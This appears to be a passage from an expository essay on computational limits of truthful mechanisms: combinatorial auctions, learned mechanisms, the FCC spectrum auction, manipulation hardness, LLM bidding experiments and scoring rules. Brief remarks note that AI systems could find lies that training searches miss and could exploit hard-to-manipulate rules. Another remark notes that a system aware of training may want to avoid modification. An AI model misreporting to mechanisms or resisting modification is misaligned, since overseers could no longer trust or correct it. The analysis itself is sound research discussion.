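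The method does not extend to all submodular valuations. *Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* gives an example with two large, equal groups of items. Half of either group gives a bidder its full value of 1, and a mixture of items from both groups raises its value toward 1 with diminishing returns. If the auctioneer assigns the bidder all of one group, the bidder receives about 63% of those items after rounding and so has a value of 1. If the auctioneer assigns it half of every item, it receives about 39% of each group, for a value of about 0.955. The expected value is therefore lower midway between the two single-group assignments than at either one, so it is not concave.

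An auctioneer who doesn't know which items belong to which group can't find the peaks with value queries, because almost any bundle they ask about contains similar numbers of items from both groups. The proof amplifies this small gap into one that grows with the number of items, m. No mechanism that is truthful in expectation and uses polynomially many value queries can guarantee a ratio better than m^γ for all submodular valuations, for some constant γ > 0.

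### Prices that other bidders determine

A universally truthful mechanism doesn't need the assumptions about risk and secrecy, because honesty is still the best strategy even for a bidder who knows the random draws in advance. With value queries, Dobzinski's limit of roughly √m for submodular valuations still applies, but demand queries allow much better ratios.

*Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla, 2020) uses fixed-price sales. Bidders arrive one at a time, and each buys its favourite bundle from the items that are left. Honesty is best because a bidder can't affect the prices it faces. Good prices exist for every auction with subadditive bidders, but calculating them requires knowing the bidders' valuations.

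The auctioneer therefore learns the prices from other bidders. With 1,024 items, it starts with about 32 candidate prices for each item, most of them double the one before, and randomly divides the bidders among six sales. In each of the first five sales, the auctioneer offers each item at a price from the middle of its remaining list. If the item sells, the auctioneer drops the lower half of the list, and otherwise the upper half. This leaves one price for each item in the sixth sale. Bidders actually buy items in only one of the six sales, which the auctioneer chooses at random.

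The search can eliminate an item's ideal price in two ways. The item may sell at a higher price, which means someone values it highly enough. Or it may remain unsold at a lower price, in which case the bidder who should get it could have bought it if the random division had put them in this sale. For each item, one of the six sales is therefore likely to do well, and choosing the real sale at random captures a share of the benefit.

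No bidder takes part in more than one sale, so none can influence its own prices. A bidder who knew its sale was only for practice would have no reason either to answer honestly or to lie.

The approximation ratio is on the order of (log log m)³ for subadditive bidders and (log log m)² for XOS and submodular bidders. For submodular bidders, the ratio had fallen from log² m (Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira, 2006) to √(log m) (Dobzinski, 2016) and then to (log log m)³ in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (Assadi and Singla, 2019). In October 2026, Qiu still cites the (log log m)² ratio as an example of what randomisation can achieve.

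For a million items, (log log m)² is about 19, while the formula for the best known deterministic mechanism gives about 229. These numbers ignore constant factors, so they are only a rough guide. By the same measure, (log log m)² improves on the older √(log m) only when there are more than 2^65,536 items. The mechanism also leaves bidders to choose their favourite bundle at given prices, which can itself be NP-hard.

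### When the designer knows the distribution of types

A designer only has to correct an algorithm's average behaviour to make it Bayesian truthful. Jason Hartline and Brendan Lucier showed in 2010 that this is possible, with almost no loss of welfare, for any approximation algorithm for social welfare when each participant's type is a single number.

Suppose a bidder's value is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Averaged over the other bidders' values, a fast algorithm lets the bidder win 60% of the time if it reports 10, but only 20% of the time if it reports 20. No payments can make this algorithm truthful, because a higher report reduces the chance of winning. The auctioneer can instead replace the report with a fresh random draw from the same two values before running the algorithm. The bidder then wins 40% of the time whatever it reports, so it can't gain by lying.

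This repair raises the bidder's average value from 5 to 6, because the original algorithm gave the bidder the item more often when the bidder valued it less. The other bidders notice no difference, because the fresh draw has the same distribution as an honest report. If there are many possible values, the auctioneer redraws only within ranges where the chance of winning would otherwise fall as the bidder's value rises.

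Types with many dimensions have no natural order from low to high. Hartline and others extended the method to such types in 2011 by drawing a set of substitute reports from the known distribution. The bidder competes for these substitutes with imaginary rivals from the same distribution, and the auctioneer matches them using VCG. The algorithm then runs on the substitute the bidder won.

To find the best match, the auctioneer has to know how much each substitute is worth to the bidder on average, given how the algorithm would respond. Calculating this exactly can be NP-hard. The auctioneer can estimate it by running the algorithm on random samples, but errors in the estimate may let the bidder gain slightly by lying.

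In *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017) showed how to remove these gains entirely. A Bernoulli factory is a procedure that uses a coin with an unknown chance p of landing heads to simulate a coin with a different chance, without estimating p. For example, flipping the coin twice and counting the result as heads only if both flips are heads gives a chance of p².

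Suppose each substitute has an average value v between 0 and 1. A single run of the algorithm gives a random value with that average, which the auctioneer can convert into a coin flip that lands heads with probability v. To make a second coin that lands heads with probability e^(λ(v−1)), the auctioneer draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, flips the first coin that many times, and counts the result as heads only if every flip is heads. The auctioneer then repeatedly picks a substitute at random and flips its second coin, choosing the first substitute whose coin lands heads. This selects each substitute with probability exactly proportional to e^(λv), although the auctioneer never learns v. If λ is 10 and two substitutes are worth 0.5 and 0.9, the auctioneer chooses the better one about 98% of the time.

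These probabilities maximise the average value plus a bonus for spreading the probability more evenly. If the bidder receives the bonus as a discount, its utility equals what the auctioneer maximises, so it does best by reporting honestly. The simple procedure can take time exponential in λ, but Dughmi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time version and extend it to the full matching problem. *Mechanism Design via the Interim Relaxation* (2024) uses another Bernoulli factory, which divides one unknown probability by another.

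The resulting mechanism is exactly Bayesian truthful and loses as little welfare as the designer likes. Its running time is polynomial in the number of possible types for each participant, or in the number of sample types needed to approximate the full set. This number can be very large in a combinatorial auction with unrestricted valuations. The designer also needs to know the true distribution of types.

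Without a known distribution, such general conversions can fail. In 2012, Shuchi Chawla, Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier studied methods that can only run a welfare algorithm and observe its outputs. They proved that no efficient method of this kind can turn every welfare algorithm into a mechanism that is truthful in expectation and roughly preserves the algorithm's worst-case approximation ratio. Their result does not rule out Lavi and Swamy's method, because that method uses the problem's constraints and works only with algorithms that come close to the fractional optimum.

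Chawla and colleagues also showed that even a known distribution is not enough if the goal is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. For example, redrawing reports might give a slow machine the workload meant for a fast one, and the delay would not average out, because the jobs are not done until the last machine finishes.

### Allowing small gains from lying

A mechanism is ε-truthful if no participant can gain more than ε by lying. In the notation of the ex-post condition,

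U(t, h(t), H(T)) ≥ U(t, a, H(T)) − ε for every t, a and T.

*Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* uses a relative guarantee: averaged over the mechanism's random draws, the payoff from honesty is at least 1 − ε times the payoff from any lie.

Tolerating small gains from lying helps when a mechanism's calculations are slightly inexact. The billboard mechanism, for example, needs the exact expected value of a random bundle. An auctioneer with only value queries can estimate this value by sampling, which makes the mechanism approximately truthful in expectation. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2014) also relaxes truthfulness, to speed up Lavi and Swamy's method. But the limit of m^γ for submodular valuations with value queries still holds under approximate truthfulness, for some fixed tolerance ε above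 zero.

A small ε limits the liar's gain but not the harm to others. Suppose bidder 1 in the three-item lottery has a value of 1.99 and, if they bid above 2, an error lowers their price from 1 to 0.99. Bidder 1 then gains about 0.003 by overbidding, but this deprives the other two bidders of any chance to win. Whether ε-truthfulness is good enough therefore depends on whether participants will bother to lie for a small reward.

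### Mechanisms that neural networks learn

In 2019, Paul Dütting and colleagues published a method that lets a computer search for auction rules by requiring only approximate honesty. Their neural network, RegretNet, takes bids as input and produces a probability for each allocation decision and a payment for each bidder. It is trained to maximise the seller's revenue while keeping regret low. A bidder's regret is the most it could gain by lying, given its true values and the other bids.

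During training, a program estimates regret by gradient ascent. It starts with a false report and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that most increases the bidder's utility. Training then adjusts the network to raise revenue and reduce the gains from misreporting that this search found. This shifts most of the computation to the designer, since a trained network can process new bids quickly.

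Measured regret is the gain from the best lie the search found, so the true regret is at least that high and may be much higher. Suppose a lie close to the truth gains 0.001, while a very different lie gains 0.30 but works only within a narrow range of reports. Gradient ascent will usually climb to the first lie and stop, because any small change from there reduces the gain. Testing more bidders with the same search may not reveal the larger gain.

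Training can even make profitable lies harder to detect, because it penalises only the lies that the search finds, and those that survive tend to be ones this kind of search misses. Checking every possible lie is feasible for two items with a few possible values each, but not for ten items if each bundle can have its own value.

For a single bidder, the designer can avoid the problem by training the network to produce a menu of priced options, and then giving the bidder its favourite. Honesty is exactly optimal for any menu the network produces. This is much harder to arrange with several bidders, because each bidder's menu may depend only on the others' reports, and the bidders' choices must not conflict.

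Michael Curry and colleagues showed in 2020 that methods for verifying neural networks can calculate the true regret for a given set of values. This gives an upper limit only for the values the designer checks, and it requires solving an optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general. An AI system that reports to a learned mechanism may also be a better optimiser than the search used in training, in which case a regret of 0.001 measured by that search doesn't limit how much the system could gain by lying.

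## Must the protocol be tractable, and for whom?

Most of the losses described so far come from requiring polynomial time or communication. Whether a designer should require tractability depends partly on who has to do the computing. An operator who can't finish the calculation can't keep the promise that honesty is in a participant's interest, and a participant may be unable to work out an honest report. But it may help the designer if a participant can't work out a profitable lie.

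### When the operator runs out of time

If finding the best outcome would take years, the operator has to use a faster algorithm instead, and VCG payments can then reward lying. Participants must also trust the operator to follow the rules. Parkes notes in *Five AI Challenges in Strategyproof Computing* that if the auctioneer can't commit to charging the second-highest bid, a second-price auction becomes one where winners pay their own bids. Trust is harder to earn when nobody can check whether an allocation is the best one.

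NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Good solvers find exact solutions to many large NP-hard problems that arise in practice, and a designer can buy more computing power. But more power helps only if the calculation is already close to feasible. If the running time doubles with each extra item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items.

A very large US auction tested both arguments in 2016 and 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting rights from television stations so it could sell the frequencies to mobile networks. The stations that stayed on air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with their neighbours. Deciding whether a given set of stations fits is NP-complete. VCG would have required finding the cheapest set of stations to buy out, which was computationally infeasible on a national scale.

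The commission instead offered each station a price that fell from round to round, and a station could leave the auction at any time and stay on air. Before each price cut, a program checked whether the station would still fit into the remaining channels if it stayed on air. If not, the price stopped falling and the commission bought the station's rights at that price. If the program ran out of time, the commission assumed the station would not fit. This could make the commission overpay, but it gave the owner of a single station no reason to lie, because the owner could only accept or refuse a price that depended on the other stations.

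Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who developed the solver, reported that it solved more than 95% of the problems that arose in simulated auctions within the short time available. The commission paid about 10 billion dollars to 175 broadcasters. The solver handled an NP-complete problem well enough for the auction, as critics of the tractability requirement would expect. But the designers had first replaced VCG with a rule that needed only yes-or-no answers from the solver and stayed truthful when it failed.

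### Leaving the hard work to a participant

In the proof of the revelation principle, the operator works out each participant's best strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm object to this in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004). They show that replacing a single complete report with several steps can reduce exponential communication and computation to linear, and that a designer can sometimes do better by giving up truthfulness and leaving a participant with a hard problem to solve.

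Conitzer (2006) proves the second claim in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, and we can retell the proof as a story about a party. A host has to invite exactly k people, some of whom are feuding. Dora tells the host her preferences. She may have one favourite guest list, which she values at 4 if it is peaceful and 3 if it includes a feud. She values any other list at 1 if it is peaceful and 0 if it isn't. She may also have no favourite, in which case she values every list at 1 or 0 in the same way. Each possible favourite is equally likely, and having no favourite is as likely as any one of them. The host's brother, who reports nothing, values a list with a feud at 2 and a peaceful one at 0. The host can use neither payments nor lotteries.

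If Dora names a favourite, the best truthful rule grants it, because refusing would lower welfare by at least 2. If she reports no favourite, the host must find a peaceful list whenever one exists, because otherwise she could get one by falsely naming it as her favourite. But finding a peaceful list of k guests is NP-hard.

Suppose the host instead chooses any list with a feud when Dora reports no favourite. This rule is easy to compute but not truthful, because Dora can gain by pretending that a peaceful list is her favourite. To do so, she has to find a peaceful list herself. Welfare is 1 if she succeeds, the same as under the best truthful rule, and 2 if she fails, so the host avoids the search without ever getting a worse result.

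The example works only if, when Dora fails to find a lie, the brother gains more than she loses. Conitzer leaves open whether a similar result holds with payments or lotteries. However, there is some practical evidence that participants can do part of the computation. *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021) points out that pay-your-bid auctions and the usual search-ad auctions are successful although neither is truthful.

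### When honesty itself is costly

The revelation principle can also fail because reporting a type takes computation. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass give the example of a player that gets 1 for doing no computation and 0 otherwise. Reporting its type truthfully can never be an equilibrium for this player.

They also give an example with two players who each hold a long string of bits, say 1,000. The strings are either identical or agree in at most nine places. Each player gets 1 for finding out which is the case, but only if it sends no more than ten bits. A mediator can compare the first ten bits of each string, and both players get 1. In a direct mechanism, each player would have to send all 1,000 bits, so both would get 0. The operator can't take over the players' old strategies without making them exceed the ten-bit limit.

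In other cases, the hard part is working out one's own type. Parkes argues that a truthful mechanism saves participants from having to model one another, which is true if they already know their own preferences. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, study participants who must work out their preferences and so must decide where to direct their effort.

Suppose a firm takes part in a second-price auction for a contract worth either 0 or 20 to it, with equal probability. It costs the firm 2 to find out which. The only rival will bid either 10 or 30, also with equal probability. If the firm works out its own value first, its average gain is 0.50, because it profits only if its value is 20 and the rival bids 10. If it can learn the rival's bid for 0.50, it can do that first and skip the work on its own value when the rival bids 30, which raises its average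 gain to 1. The firm bids honestly in both cases, but it has a reason to investigate its rival.

Larson and Sandholm proved that no direct mechanism can avoid this problem in general and keep participants honest unless it does their computation for them or ignores their reports. An AI system asked whether a program is secure faces a similar choice about how much effort to put into its answer.

### Appeals in place of lies

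Under VCG payments, a participant gains from lying only when the lie improves the algorithm's outcome. Nisan and Ronen therefore designed the second-chance mechanism to let participants offer such improvements without lying. Each participant reports its values and may add an appeal, a program that takes everyone's reports as input and outputs alternative reports for the algorithm to try. The operator runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each set of alternatives, chooses the outcome with the highest welfare according to the original reports, and charges VCG payments.

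In the earlier greedy auction, bidder 1 values a pair of items at 10 and gains by bidding 5 if the other two bids are 7 and 6, but not if they are 7 and 1. With an appeal, bidder 1 can report 10 and ask the operator to try the greedy rule with a bid of 5 as well, without having to guess the other bids. If the other bids are 7 and 6, the appeal leads to an allocation worth 13, and the operator uses it. If they are 7 and 1, the appeal leads to an allocation worth only 8, and the operator keeps the one worth 10.

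The operator sets a time limit for each appeal. With 100 participants, a one-minute limit, and an algorithm that also takes a minute to run, the appeals take a little over three hours on one machine. If everyone reports honestly, welfare is at least as high as it would be with the algorithm alone.

Honesty is still not a dominant strategy in the usual sense, because a lie might lead to a better outcome than any appeal finds. Nisan and Ronen therefore define a weaker condition, feasible dominance, which an action meets if the participant knows of no situation in which another action would be better for it. They compare this to submitting a chess program. Nobody knows the perfect program, but a player may know of no opponent against which a different program would do better than the one submitted.

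They prove that an honest, feasibly dominant action exists if the participant knows only about the algorithm, not the other participants' appeals, and if the time limit is a large enough multiple of the time the participant needs to work out its lies. The participant puts everything it knows into its appeal. If it would have lied in response to the others' reports, the appeal tries that lie. The operator then uses the participant's true values to compare the results of honesty and of the lie. Lying outright would give the operator fewer outcomes to choose from and false values to judge them by.

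Several copies of the same AI model might predict one another's appeals, which would violate an assumption of the theorem. A system that can search for much longer than the time limit allows could not put all its knowledge into an appeal. Nisan and Ronen looked for natural limits on computing power that would make honesty an ordinary equilibrium, but found none.

### Lies that are hard to find

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that computational hardness could protect such rules. They found a voting rule under which it is NP-hard to work out whether a dishonest ballot would make a chosen candidate win. In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses in its parliamentary elections.

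Conitzer shows how to make many familiar voting rules hard to manipulate by adding a preliminary round. The organisers pair up the candidates, and the less popular one in each pair drops out before the usual count. If the other votes leave 50 pairs tied, one manipulator's ballot can decide each pair separately, which gives more than a quadrillion possible sets of survivors. To prove that choosing among them is NP-hard, Conitzer constructs votes in which each pair represents a variable in a logical formula. The manipulator's candidate wins only if the survivors correspond to a way of making the formula true. If the organisers draw the pairs at random after the vote, even calculating a candidate's chance of winning is, as far as anyone knows, harder than solving an NP-complete problem.

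All these results concern the worst case, and those about preliminary rounds also require an unlimited number of candidates. Conitzer and Sandholm later proved an impossibility result suggesting that no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate.

A manipulator may not need a clever algorithm. In 2008, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied elections with three candidates in which every voter's ranking is random. They assumed that the voting rule treats all candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship. If a randomly chosen voter replaces their honest ballot with a random one, their chance of benefiting is at least on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of voters. A voter who knows the other ballots can therefore often find a profitable lie, if one exists, by trying ballots at random. In 2010, Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel proved a similar result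 for four or more candidates, where the chance may be smaller but shrinks only polynomially.

These theorems show that NP-hardness alone is weak protection against lying. They don't show how often people could profit from lying, because real voters do not rank candidates at random. The television auction also suggests that the protection is weak, since if an operator's NP-hard problems are often easy in practice, the ones a liar must solve may be too.

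Hardness is a less reliable defence against more capable AI reporters. A person is unlikely to test thousands of ballots before voting, but an AI system that can simulate the voting rule might. Making honesty a dominant strategy avoids this weakness, because honesty is then best however much the participant can compute. Greater capability can also help the designer by making it easier for participants to answer honestly. In a debate, hardness can even protect a dishonest debater whose obfuscated argument has a flaw that nobody can find.

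### Making the dominant strategy obvious

A dominant strategy can affect a participant's choice only if they recognise it or trust someone who does. In the sealed-bid auction, Anna might consider bidding 70 for a painting worth 60 to her. A bid of 60 could leave her with nothing, while a bid of 70 could win the painting for 1 euro. To see that bidding 60 is at least as good, she must compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

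In an ascending auction, she doesn't need to make these comparisons. When the price is 40, leaving gives her zero, and planning to stay until 60 can't give her less. When the price reaches 60, leaving still gives her zero, and staying can't give her more. Shengwu Li introduced the general condition, obvious strategy-proofness, in 2017. A mechanism meets it if, at every point where a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst possible result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best possible result of departing.

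Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal showed that the falling-price format of the television auction is obviously strategy-proof for owners of a single station. Some other truthful mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. In a common method of assigning school places, students rank the schools and apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, and the others apply to their next choice. Ranking honestly is a dominant strategy, but Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) explain in *Engineering Simplicity* that an obviously strategy-proof version exists only for some of the ways schools might prioritise students.

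The simpler decisions also require more communication. If a price rises from 0 to 49 dollars in steps of 50 cents, a bidder may have to make almost 100 decisions instead of submitting one bid.

### How language models bid

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models in simulated auctions where three copies of the same model bid against one another. The researchers told each copy its value and instructed it to maximise its expected profit. The results therefore show whether a model finds the dominant strategy, not whether it would be honest about its own aims.

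The table gives the average distance between a bid and the bidder's true value, as a percentage of the average value. In the first column, values are independent. In the others, values share a common component, so a bidder with a high value tends to have rivals with high values. Bidders in the closed clock auction can't see when others leave. A dash means the researchers obtained fewer than 30 usable bids. They estimated the figures for people from published experiments.

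| Bidder | Sealed bids, independent values | Sealed bids, related values | Open clock | Closed clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7 | 9.6 | 5.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 8.0 | – | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2 | 1.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 53.1 | – | – |

Only 31% of GPT-4o's sealed bids for items with independent values were within 2% of the true value, and 81% of the rest were too low. People usually bid too high in the same kind of auction. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the true value. It produced no usable clock bids because it stated the dominant strategy instead of going through the prices one by one.

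A smaller experiment also found a large difference between models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two models. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid exactly its value in all 30. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner did so in only one, although the bidder with the highest value won every time. Counting exact matches makes the smaller model look worse than it was, because a bidder with a value of 90 who faces a highest rival bid of 65 wins at the same price whether it bids 75, 90 or 100.

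Zhu and colleagues examined why models fail to bid their values. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, with values between $0 and $49, and asked each bidder to write a short plan first. In sealed-bid auctions, the most common plan was to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. The four models' average underbids ranged from $0.50 to $5.30. When the price rose during the auction and bidders weren't told when others left, the range fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. Gemma improved most, from $5.30 to $0.30.

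These models are well behind the current frontier, and Zhu and colleagues chose them because they still made mistakes. More capable models were already close to truthful, so a simpler format had little left to improve.

Better explanations of the sealed-bid auction also helped. Telling the models that their bid decides whether they win, but not what they pay, reduced the average error from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars. Also describing what happens when a bidder wins or loses reduced it to 1.29. The evidence for both improvements is weaker after a statistical correction for testing 20 prompts. In the school-assignment method, explaining that a rejection only sends a student's application to the next school on their list cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs of schools from 4.2% to 0.2%.

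Encouraging the models to reason more did not reliably help. Prompting them to think about what opponents would do increased the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Prompting them to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not clearly improve. The explanation about winning and paying did improve the bids, even though none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point.

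## How costly is it to reward honest answers that can be checked later?

When a forecaster reports a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, everyone can see by tomorrow evening whether it rained. The operator can then reward honesty with a few arithmetic operations, which is far less computation than a combinatorial auction requires. Rewarding honesty takes much more computation when one forecast covers many events or influences the events it describes. If the answer is written text, someone also has to turn it into claims that the operator can check.

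### Paying for a probability

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r of rain. It loses (1 − r)² points if it rains and r² points if it doesn't. Glenn Brier proposed this quadratic rule in 1950. If the forecaster believes that the probability is p, its average loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest average loss. With a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25.

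The logarithmic rule scores a reported probability of rain, r, as ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. If the believed probability is p, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected score is highest at the honest report, r = p. With a belief of 0.7, the honest report scores −0.61 on average and a report of 0.9 scores −0.76.

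A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some natural rules are not proper. For example, a rule could subtract 1 − r from the forecaster's score when it rains and r when it doesn't, where r is the reported probability of rain. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 by reporting 1.

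An operator can also make a proper rule improper by adjusting the scores afterwards. Meteorologists often compare a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast, such as the usual frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper. Suppose the operator divides the forecaster's loss by that of a 20% reference forecast, which is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't. An error on a dry day then counts 16 times as much as the same error on a wet day. For a single day, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 50% gets the best expected score by reporting about 6%. Such hedging gains a negligible advantage when the operator averages over many forecasts before dividing.

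Finding a proper rule takes the designer almost no work. The designer can start with any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards throughout. For a report r, the designer takes the straight line that touches the curve at r, and sets the score to the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief p then expects a score equal to the line's height at p. Each line lies below the curve except where it touches it, so the forecaster expects the highest score from reporting p. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, every strictly proper rule has this form.

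### Why the limits on auctions do not apply

An auctioneer has to choose among many allocations, and bidders may gain by steering a fast algorithm towards a better allocation. The operator of a scoring rule for weather forecasts only has to calculate each forecaster's payment from the weather and that forecaster's own report. Ten forecasters therefore require ten separate calculations, and if each cares only about its own score, honesty is a dominant strategy for all of them.

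Small errors also do little harm. If a forecaster can only estimate its belief to within 0.01, the error lowers its average score under the quadratic rule by at most 0.0001, and the forecaster still does best by reporting its best estimate.

Forming a good belief may take effort. Suppose a forecaster starts with a belief of 50% and could find out for certain whether the event will happen, which would reduce its average quadratic loss from 0.25 to zero. If it minds the work as much as a loss of 0.40 points, it will stay ignorant and honestly report 50%. Doubling all the losses raises the reduction to 0.50, which makes the work worthwhile, and keeps the rule proper.

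These results all assume that the forecaster cares only about its average score. Suppose somebody also rewards it for predicting rain, so that it gains an extra 0.1 × r. Its best report under the quadratic rule is then 0.05 above its true belief. If the operator multiplies all the losses by ten, the exaggeration shrinks to 0.005 but doesn't disappear.

An AI system may not care about its score. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt telling a language model that its estimate of a patient's risk will be scored by squared error. This gives the model a reason to be honest only if it wants a good score. Training on the score changes the model directly, but *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a system that knows it is in training may want to avoid modification. Eliciting honest reports from agents with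 aims other than a good score requires different rules.

### Many events at once

Fifty yes-or-no events have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, more than a quadrillion, which is too many for a forecaster to list a probability for each. The logarithmic rule doesn't require a full list, because the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the combination that happened. The quadratic rule also uses the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, though the operator could estimate that sum by sampling.

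The forecaster has to commit to its probabilities before the events, because otherwise it could claim to have been certain of whatever happened. It can do this by submitting a program that gives the probability of the first event, then the probability of the second given the result of the first, and so on. The operator later runs the program on the actual results and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to those 50 results. Probabilities built this way always sum to 1 over all combinations of results, so nobody has to check the total.

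A prediction market over the same combinations can require much more computation. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) studies Robin Hanson's market maker, a program that always offers a price for every bet. The prices imply a probability for each combination. A trader who changes these probabilities earns the logarithmic score of the new ones minus that of the old ones, multiplied by a constant b. A trader who wants only to maximize average profit on the current trade therefore does best to move the prices to match its own beliefs.

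The market maker's losses stay manageable. With b = 100 dollars, a market over all combinations of 50 events loses at most about 3,466 dollars, the same maximum loss as for 50 separate markets. But the prices are hard to calculate. The market maker assigns a weight to each combination, and each purchase increases the weights of the combinations in which the bet pays. The price of a bet that pays one dollar is the total weight of the combinations in which it pays, divided by the total weight of all combinations.

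Chen and colleagues prove that calculating these prices is #P-hard, even if traders can bet only that at least one of two things will happen. NP is a class of problems about whether a solution exists, while #P covers counting the solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. It would also yield one for every problem in NP, because a count of the solutions shows whether there are any. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. For example, a computer can quickly find a combination of outcomes that meets a list of conditions of the form "A or B happens", but nobody knows a fast way to count them all.

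The proof uses prices to count the combinations of events that meet a list of conditions. Suppose there are ten events, giving 1,024 combinations, each with an initial weight of 1. By betting enough on a condition, a trader can multiply the weight of every combination that meets it by 1,024. After the trader does this for each of k conditions, a combination that meets all of them has a weight of 1,024ᵏ, and any other has at most 1,024ᵏ⁻¹. If at least one combination meets every condition, the others have a combined weight of less than 1,024ᵏ, so dividing the total weight by 1,024ᵏ and rounding down gives the number that meet every condition. The trader can work out the total weight from the prices before and after each purchase, so a fast way to calculate prices would also be a fast way to count these combinations.

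This is a worst-case result, and some markets are easier to price. In a knockout tournament, a polynomial-time algorithm can price bets on how far each team will advance. For bets on the finishing positions of horses, exact pricing is #P-hard, but Chen and colleagues give an approximate method that limits the market maker's losses. With 20 horses, it stores 400 prices instead of a weight for each of more than two quintillion possible rankings.

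The forecaster can face the same difficulty as the market maker. Suppose it knows that the 50 events are independent and each has a 50% chance of happening. If the operator asks for the probability that a list of "A or B" conditions all hold, the exact answer is the number of combinations of outcomes that meet every condition, divided by 2⁵⁰. Computing this answer is #P-hard in general, although the operator can score it quickly. The forecaster can instead estimate the probability by sampling combinations at random. The quadratic rule penalizes a small error only slightly, but the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty if the forecaster estimates zero for a rare event and the event happens.

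### Forecasts that change what happens

Some forecasts affect the outcomes they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because any figure above 70% brings the risk down to 20%, and any other figure leaves it at 90%.

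Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster does best to report exactly 70%, which gives an average loss of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The patient then gets no extra care, which is the worst outcome for the patient. Any report that triggers the extra care gives the forecaster an average loss above 0.41.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and score only the forecast for the option it chooses. If the forecaster honestly reports 20% with extra care and 90% without, the hospital gives the care and the forecaster loses 0.16 on average. If the forecaster falsely reports 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the forecaster loses only 0.09 on average. The false forecast is never scored because nobody observes what would have happened with the care.

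The forecaster gains because death is more predictable at a risk of 90% than at 20%. Every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event rewards certainty like this, because the expected score for an honest forecast is a convex function of the event's probability. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem for a single forecaster if the decision maker always picks the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to say which outcomes are good.

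Hudson discusses two earlier ways around this result. The decision maker can take every action with some probability, but the hospital would then have to withhold care from some patients at random. The decision maker can also let the forecaster choose the action and reward the forecaster in proportion to how good the outcome is. But that requires the designer to put a value on every outcome, which is difficult when the designer's aims are hard to specify.

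### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The scores always add up to zero. With two forecasters and the quadratic rule, let q be the true probability of death under the chosen treatment, r one forecaster's report for that treatment and r′ its rival's. The first forecaster's average score is

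(r′ − q)² − (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which made predictable outcomes attractive, affects both forecasters equally and cancels out.

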